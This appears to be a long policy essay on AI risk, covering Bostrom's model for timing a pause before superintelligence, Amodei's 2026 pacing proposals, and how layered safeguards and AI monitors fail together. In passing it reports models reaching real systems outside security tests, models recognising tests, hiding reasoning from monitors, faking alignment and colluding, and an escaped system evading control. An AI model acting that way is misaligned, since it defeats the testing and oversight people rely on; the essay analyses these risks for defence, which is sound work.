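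The two views are partly compatible. Finding a flaw in software gives a clear result, and developers can test a repair before releasing it, which helps to explain the record number of patches. But AI cannot yet safely install those patches in a busy hospital. Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and to keep improving their security by traditional means until automated defence is reliable.

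Defenders may be at a greater disadvantage in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can update millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate millions of people that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already widely available online, and that restricting access to dangerous materials works whether or not an attacker has used AI. This is a good argument for screening, but AI could still increase the number of people capable of an attack. If screening misses 1% of dangerous orders and AI increases those orders tenfold, ten times as many will get through unless screeners cut their miss rate to 0.1%.

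Some of the time to prepare may already be gone. Toner judged in 2025 that people could clearly foresee models that help novices create known pathogens, which meant the buffer for that capability had begun. Going by the lags measured in 2026, open-weight models have long since passed the general ability of the models Toner was describing. Unless developers kept the relevant biology out of them, defenders can no longer count on that buffer.

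### Systems that escape control

Adaptation helps least against an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes. Toner excludes this danger from the argument because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The buffer that protects people from misuse is the time between responsible developers gaining a dangerous capability and criminals gaining it. There is no such buffer if the first system with the capability is itself the adversary.

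Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main defences against misaligned AI also lie downstream. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. In their view, an organisation would not let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

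Events in 2026 give this reply some support. During security tests that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better ordinary security would probably have stopped many of these intrusions. But nobody had chosen to give the models access to these systems, so giving models responsibility more gradually would not have prevented the intrusions.

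Ordinary security may also stop working as models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC's response on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. The test network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company might do better. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, they could match this performance by about mid-2027.

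Downstream defences could still slow an escaped system that needed money, stolen accounts or more computers. They would be much less useful against one that found new weaknesses faster than people could fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor advise changing course if AI develops differently than they expect, but with such a system, that would depend on people noticing in time to switch it off.

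## The case for slowing down late, when dangerous systems are near

People would have more time to notice a dangerous system if its developers moved more slowly. Some campaigners want a slowdown as soon as governments will agree to one. Others would wait until dangerous systems are close, because they expect a month of delay to achieve far more then and worry that an early pause would leave the public unwilling to accept a later one.

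Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed argument for slowing down late in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He calculates how long developers should hold back a powerful system while they make it safer. He treats superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) together, because his argument doesn't depend on the difference.

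### Surgery on a dying patient

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence under human control might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Not building it is therefore dangerous too.

He uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard would also count everyone who might be born later, but he leaves that analysis for future work.

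His first step is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies about 1,400 more years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

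This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, which might be better than either.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die of other causes in the meantime. A simplified version of the model shows how to balance the two. Suppose that people die at a rate *m* of 1/40 a year before launch. The risk of launching starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 50% a year, so after *t* years it is *p*(*t*) = 0.2 × e^(−0.5*t*). A person's chance of living until the launch and then surviving it is

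e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*/0.5 = 0.05. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to about 4.8%, after about 2.9 years. After that, further delay loses more lives than it saves.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 12.1% | 85.7% |
| 2.9 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
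| 5 years | 1.6% | 86.8% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 77.8% |

After a ten-year wait the launch is almost safe, but the average person is worse off than with an immediate launch, because more than a fifth of people have died waiting. Launching two years before the best date lowers the chance of survival by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for launching two years after it. Someone who is unsure of the numbers should therefore lean towards waiting longer.

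The average also combines people whose interests conflict. With the same launch risk, someone who expects to live another eight years does best if the launch happens immediately, while someone who expects another 60 years does best if it happens after 3.6 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

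This simplified case leaves out the value of the years before launch, the quality of life afterwards, any preference for having good things sooner, and the interests of people not yet born. It assumes that safety research progresses steadily and that everyone knows the risk.

Bostrom's own model counts expected years of life. If *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after launch, the best delay is

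*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The appendices of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary the paper's assumptions. The table shows the best delay before launching a system that starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above, and a negative result means launching at once.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
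|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The best delay is three or four years under all these assumptions if safety research moves quickly, but could be anything from zero to 29 years if it moves slowly. The model is therefore least useful when research is slow, which is the situation that most worries people who want a long pause. Nobody has a reliable measure of how fast the risk is falling.

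Launching on the best date can still be very dangerous. In the middle column of the last row, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and then accept a 21% chance of extinction.

### Studying the real system

The model so far assumes that risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall much faster once the dangerous system exists, so he divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before deploying the system widely. Researchers can test the system under controlled conditions, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting jump in the rate of safety progress a "safety windfall", and it fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

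In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Phase 2 goes as follows:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Annual fall in risk | Total fall over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| Last | Unlimited | 2% | – |

The central reason for saving a slowdown until late is that less than four months with the real system reduces the risk by 30%, while the preceding five years reduce it by only 23%.

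The best length for a pause in this scenario depends on how dangerous AGI would be if someone could launch it today. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best choice is no pause for an initial risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 9.4 months for 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 5.7 years for 99%.

Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur across the scenarios because the first and second stages end at those points. The lengths come from a timetable that Bostrom chose for illustration and did not base on measurements. The more general lesson, that people should pause when they are learning fastest, would still hold under a different timetable.

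Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the first half is more controversial. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 50%, if someone could make AGI available immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% on the original schedule, but the benefits would arrive five years sooner.

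A person can accept the argument for a late pause and still reject the argument for hurrying, because the first needs only the claim that researchers learn faster from the real system, while the second depends on counting the people who would die during those five years. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment.

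Medical progress could also make waiting less harmful. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds when Phase 2 began, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks it more likely that systems just short of AGI would make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

### Letting tests decide

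A developer may not know how dangerous a new system is, so Bostrom replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that responds to test results. In his model, the initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test whenever they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

Suppose, for example, that a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. If it passes one test, the chance that it carries the higher risk falls from 50% to 17%. If it fails, that chance rises to 94%. The developer can launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, which a fixed launch date would not allow.

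In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing leaves people better off on average in both scenarios.

These gains assume that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them might fail only 10% of the time despite carrying an 80% risk. In the case with two possibilities, a pass would then leave a 49% chance that the system was dangerous, so the developer would have learned almost nothing. This is a practical concern because models have reportedly hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Bostrom also stresses that tests are of little use unless decision-makers are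 willing to act on bad results.

### How an early pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. Many of these dangers would exist whenever the pause began, but two of them, lost credibility and overhang, are especially serious for an early pause.

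If a pause comes long before any visible danger, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another. In the five-year scenario, an extra year before AGI exists cuts the risk by 5%, while a year spent studying the finished system cuts it by 43%. If a one-year late pause were otherwise certain, an early pause that lowered the chance of the late one by more than about seven percentage points would do more harm than good.

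History offers only a weak test of this worry. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Developers carried on, and no catastrophe followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, but he now wants a slowdown. The failed call evidently did not make later ones impossible. However, an actual pause would have cost far more than a failed call and might have left more resentment.

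An overhang builds up if a pause stops the training of new models while chips and algorithms keep improving. If AI then improves suddenly when the pause ends, people will have missed the chance to adapt to the weaker systems that would have come in between.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, a training run after a two-year halt could achieve as much as a run nine times larger could have before the halt, even without new chips. After a 90-day halt, it could match a run only about 30% larger. Overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one.

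Bostrom gives no historical example of an overhang, and no pause in frontier AI has lasted long enough to provide one. The jump would probably be smaller than this calculation implies. Companies would order fewer chips if they expected a long halt. Researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a new algorithm works at scale, so progress in algorithms would probably slow too. Governments could also lift the limit in steps, as the *AI 2040* plan proposes for its ceiling on capabilities.

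On the other hand, AI systems now do some of the research. If a pause halted only training, existing models could still be used to search for better algorithms, and the overhang could build up faster than it would have in the past. This strengthens the case for restricting chips and research, as well as training, during a long pause.

### Work that cannot wait

Even if a slowdown comes late, some work should start early. In his 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when a given amount of work does the most good. He argued that it is often better to leave detailed technical work until people know what the dangerous technology looks like, because distant dangers are hard to see clearly. But work that sets a field's direction should start early, because changing course becomes harder over time. People should also start early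 on improving their skills and recruiting others, since both make later work more productive.

A late start can be hard to make up for because the number of inspectors a government can train depends on how many it already has. If every inspector could train one more each year, a government that started with one inspector would have 32 after five years. If it started only one year before it needed them, it would have two.

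On this reasoning, researchers can wait until a system exists to study its flaws, but governments need to work out much earlier how to verify that a rival has stopped training. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support this kind of preparation through an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

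### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September, Amodei took up the letter's theme and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a group of agents. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

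Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers could have made little use of the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how more capable systems go wrong. He thinks current models are excellent for learning this. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

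This supports Bostrom's claim that safety research speeds up when researchers have the right systems to study. But if current models are already this informative, part of the windfall has arrived before AGI. That makes the two phases harder to separate, and it may already be time to slow down.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors.
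- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties, so this step needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Part of the evaluators' job is to make a later slowdown credible, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

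*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns these ideas into an outline for legislation. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how quickly AI systems could build their own successors. A company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

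Such a wait is similar in length to the first stage of Bostrom's pause. At the rate of progress he assumes for that stage, 60 days would cut the risk by about 18%, and 90 days by about 26%. Unlike Bostrom's single pause, Amodei's wait would recur with each much stronger model. A 60-day wait would therefore limit a company to about six such models a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however quickly its AI systems could build their successors.

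Amodei's rule would also apply earlier in a model's life than Bostrom's pause. The wait would begin before the model had helped to create a more powerful one. Bostrom's pause comes before wide deployment, when a company may already have used the system internally for months.

A company could avoid the wait by making several improvements that each fell just short of the regulators' definition of "much stronger". Regulators would therefore need to measure the total improvement since the last wait, using tests that models could not easily manipulate.

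Amodei's proposals also serve his company's interests to some extent. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time and let them keep their commercial advantage. Keeping that advantage makes a slowdown easier for leading companies to accept, but it gives smaller competitors a reason to suspect that the rules are meant to protect the leaders.

### A lead of a few months

A company ahead of its rivals can pause without anyone's permission and still keep its lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it requires no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. He also observes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

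This is far too short for most of the pauses in his own model. With a three-month lead, a company in the five-year scenario could reduce the risk by about 26%. The best pause for an initial risk of 50% lasts 1.3 years and reduces that risk by 48%. To get the rest of the benefit, the company would have to persuade its rivals to stop as well. A slowdown that is only worthwhile late therefore depends on agreements that people must prepare in advance.

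A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to lead to excessive bureaucracy and a shift towards military development. A worldwide prohibition with strict enforcement could avoid some of this, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent. If American and Chinese developers are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close, he suggests a more limited arrangement in which both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors might check that their biggest data centres were idle.

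Competition could prevent even this plan from working. Bostrom hopes that company leaders and policymakers will think more about long-term strategy once AGI exists. But the system would also be most valuable then, and developers would be most afraid of losing to a rival. They would probably find it easier to agree on the conditions for a pause beforehand, while none of them knows who will be ahead.

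### Recognising the moment

A late slowdown also requires people to know when dangerous systems are near. Bostrom models the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that AI might improve and enter the economy gradually. There would then be no obvious day to start Phase 2.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Amodei's confident prediction that people in the industry and in Washington would know if AI reached the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its abilities or its aims.

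If this happened, people could completely miss the best time to pause, and might keep using the system in the belief that it was still one of the weaker ones. One precaution is to set the trigger well below the level that people consider dangerous and accept some false alarms. Another is to wait after every large improvement, as Amodei proposes, so that nobody has to identify the one model that matters. Both precautions start the slowdown earlier and make it less focused on the most useful moment.

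### Future generations and consent

The strongest disagreement with Bostrom is over whose interests to count. Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly how long and how well they live. Many people also want their descendants to exist, or do not want humanity to end. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live a thousand years.

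Readers made similar points in the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, including a world they can understand. Another critic observed that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. A third pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI.

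Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting standard as a complete view, but thinks it deserves some weight among other moral considerations, so its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One reader supported him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad.

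The choice makes a large difference in the simplified model. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the downside of waiting is the chance that something else causes extinction first. In the formula, that chance, assumed here to be 0.1% a year, replaces the annual death rate of 1/40. If the launch risk again starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the best wait rises from 2.9 to 9.2 years, and the risk at launch falls from 4.8% to 0.2%.

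The difference is much larger when safety research is slow. If the launch risk falls at only 5% a year, the average existing person does best if the system launches immediately, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 46 years. Even if other dangers carried a 0.5% chance of extinction each year, the second person should still wait about 16 years. No company's lead could last that long, and a pause of that length would be subject to the full overhang problem.

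The surgery analogy also raises the question of consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a related criticism by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it does not establish a company's right to act on the results. Obtaining the world's consent would take a long time, so anyone who wants it would have to start seeking it well before the system was ready.

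## Do the layers fail together?

A government might license training runs, require tests before release, and hold a slowdown in reserve for when dangerous systems are near. If officials base all three decisions on the same tests, a model that cheats on those tests gets past all three protections. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several layers fail at once. The value of having several layers depends on how often this happens.

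### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Three layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, which strikes 1% of the time and defeats every layer. When it doesn't strike, each layer fails on its own about 9.1% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

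0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding a fourth layer barely helps, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Halving the probability of the shared cause would cut the joint failure rate of three layers to about 0.6%. Someone who already has three decent layers should therefore find out what those layers have in common before building a fourth.

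A shared cause also weakens the argument for splitting a budget. In the earlier example, six units of money split evenly between prevention, response and resilience divided the risk by 27, while spending it all on one layer divided the risk by 7. If a tenth of the original risk comes from a cause that the money doesn't affect, those figures fall to about 7.5 and 4.4. Splitting the money is still better, but by much less.

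Testing cannot rule out a rare shared cause. After *n* independent trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support the one-in-ten-billion figure that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives for ten independent layers, the tester would need about 30 billion trials without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly found that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low.

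### The hazards that get through are the strong ones

Layers can also fail together because some hazards are harder for all of them to stop. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 90 weak and 10 strong. Prevention stops 80% of the weak hazards and response stops 90%, but each stops only 20% of the strong ones.

| | Weak | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards at the start | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Hazards that get past prevention | 18 | 8 | 26 |
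| Hazards that also get past response | 1.8 | 6.4 | 8.2 |

Of 100 hazards, prevention fails to stop 26. Response would fail to stop 17 if it faced all 100. Multiplying the two failure rates predicts 4.4 catastrophes, but 8.2 occur, because strong hazards make up a tenth of all hazards but nearly a third of those that get past prevention.

The formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoids this error because it uses the rate at which response fails once prevention has failed, here 8.2/26, or about 32%. But this rate can change when prevention changes. If prevention improves to stop 90% of the weak hazards, the total number of hazards that get past it falls by more than a third, from 26 to 17, while catastrophes fall by only 11%, from 8.2 to 7.3. Response now fails against 43% of the hazards that reach it, even though response itself has not become worse.

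If prevention instead stopped 60% of the strong hazards, only four fewer hazards would get past it, but catastrophes would fall by 39%. An AI company that blocks 99% of harmful requests may likewise reduce the danger very little if the remaining 1% come from its most skilled attackers. People who run the later layers should test them against whatever gets past the earlier ones.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, might slow research on a treatment. One disaster can also disable the protection against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack had diverted traffic from another airport. The congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

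### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai wrote *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to find out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. Three of the seven techniques they consider are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. Developers can reward answers that people rate highly, have another AI do the rating, or use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model and hope that it learns to do better than the supervisor. The other four are:

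- debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

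The paper's summary table conflicts in places with its discussion of the individual techniques. The entries here follow the discussion, which gives reasons for each judgement.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| A model learns to behave well in training but not in new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | The three cheap techniques, debate, Scientist AI |
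| A model begins pretending to be aligned early in its development | The three cheap techniques, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weaker supervisors, debate, iterated amplification |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | The three cheap techniques, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | The three cheap techniques, debate |
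| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Five of the seven conditions could make all three cheap techniques fail, because these rely on the same training process and on a supervisor who can judge the results. A company that uses all three may therefore be little better protected than if it used only one. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine it with the usual training process.

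Dung and Mai also conclude that it can be worth developing a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. If a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails independently 40% of the time cuts the joint failure rate to 4%, while adding one that fails in exactly the same cases leaves it at 10%.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than measurement and covers only a sample of techniques and conditions. Counting shared conditions also doesn't measure how often techniques would fail together, since one likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones. They left out safety testing, monitoring and governance, which they think could add useful protection because these measures work so differently. Their results therefore concern safeguards combined at one stage, when developers train the model.

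### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers have measured shared failures directly. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. In the best-known test of this method, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

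After each of the 27 programs had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so similar teaching was an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggested that testing catches unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, which is another case of the strong hazards getting through.

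The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's supporters criticised them anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused these critics of misdescribing their work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from different agents, models and programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests in a million, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

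Combining the programs still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three programs combined by majority vote failed 131 times on average. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Majority voting can correct an error that only one of the three programs makes, but not an error that two of them share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models therefore helps, but their failures are still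 far from independent.

### Different models, similar errors

AI companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so monitors may become less independent of the models they check as both improve.

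Panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

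Some of these errors may not be real. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, even on items where people often disagreed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

On the other hand, correlations between pairs of models can understate the danger that all of them fail. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, if exactly one fails the rest of the time. Or they might never all fail together, if exactly two fail whenever any do. Measurements of pairs cannot distinguish these cases.

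*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a gap of this kind. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

Independence is also not the only thing that matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two monitors both accept a false claim:

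*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each monitor accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each monitor accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each monitor's rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

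When Gorbett and colleagues measured real models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' internal activity in another way, joint acceptance rose slightly. A company choosing a second monitor should therefore put accuracy ahead of who made it.

These experiments all used programming tasks, quizzes or simple claims rather than determined attacks. They are good evidence against relying on several similar AI monitors, but they did not test whether different kinds of safeguard, such as a company's monitor and a DNA supplier's screening system, would miss the same attack.

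### When another safeguard does harm

An extra layer can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In 2004 Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards might make the sites less secure. A new guard could be an insider who helps thieves get past the others. Guards may pay less attention when they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder. And people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

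Suppose thieves attack once, each guard has an independent 10% chance of missing them, and each guard also has a 1% chance of being an insider who can let them past everyone. The theft succeeds 10.9% of the time with one guard, 3.0% with two, 3.1% with three and 4.0% with four. Adding a third or fourth guard makes theft more likely because the extra risk of an insider outweighs the extra protection.

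Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. Bunn expected the same problem wherever managers decide how many people to assign to safety-critical work.

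A monitor with access to a model's weights or tools gives an attacker one more thing to compromise. A company and its outside evaluators may each rely on the other's checks. A company with more safeguards may also release riskier models. If a new safeguard halves the chance of harm from each release but leads the company to make three times as many risky releases, the expected harm rises by half.

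Layers placed far apart can still fail together. An AI company might neglect its biological safeguards because it expects DNA suppliers to screen orders, while the suppliers assume that AI models will refuse to help attackers. Regulators can counter this by holding each organisation to its own standard, however good the other layers appear to be.

### Spread out or stacked

Layers at different points in the chain often have different information, which makes them less likely to miss the same thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with an AI assistant and assumed failure rates. The model's own refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers together cut the success rate of a direct attack to 6%. But none of the three can detect a request for documents that the user has no right to see, so these requests always succeed. Adding access controls to the documents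 cuts the success rate of these requests to 2%. The book also warns that filters trained on English may all miss an attack written in another language.

Weaker layers can be worth accepting in exchange for this variety. Suppose three monitors of the same model each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures have a shared cause that defeats all three. They then fail together about 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the three layers are data filtering, monitoring and DNA screening. Each fails 20% of the time, but a shared cause defeats all three only 1% of the time. If their other failures are independent, they fail together 1.7% of the time, even though each layer fails twice as often as each monitor in the first set. With the same 1% shared cause, the varied set remains the better choice until each of its layers fails about 35% of the time.

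Diversity is therefore a good reason to spread layers along the chain when the later ones have a reasonable chance of working. When they don't, as may be true of an escaped superintelligence, the diversity has to come from measures that act before the escape, such as limits on chips, isolated computers and human reviewers.

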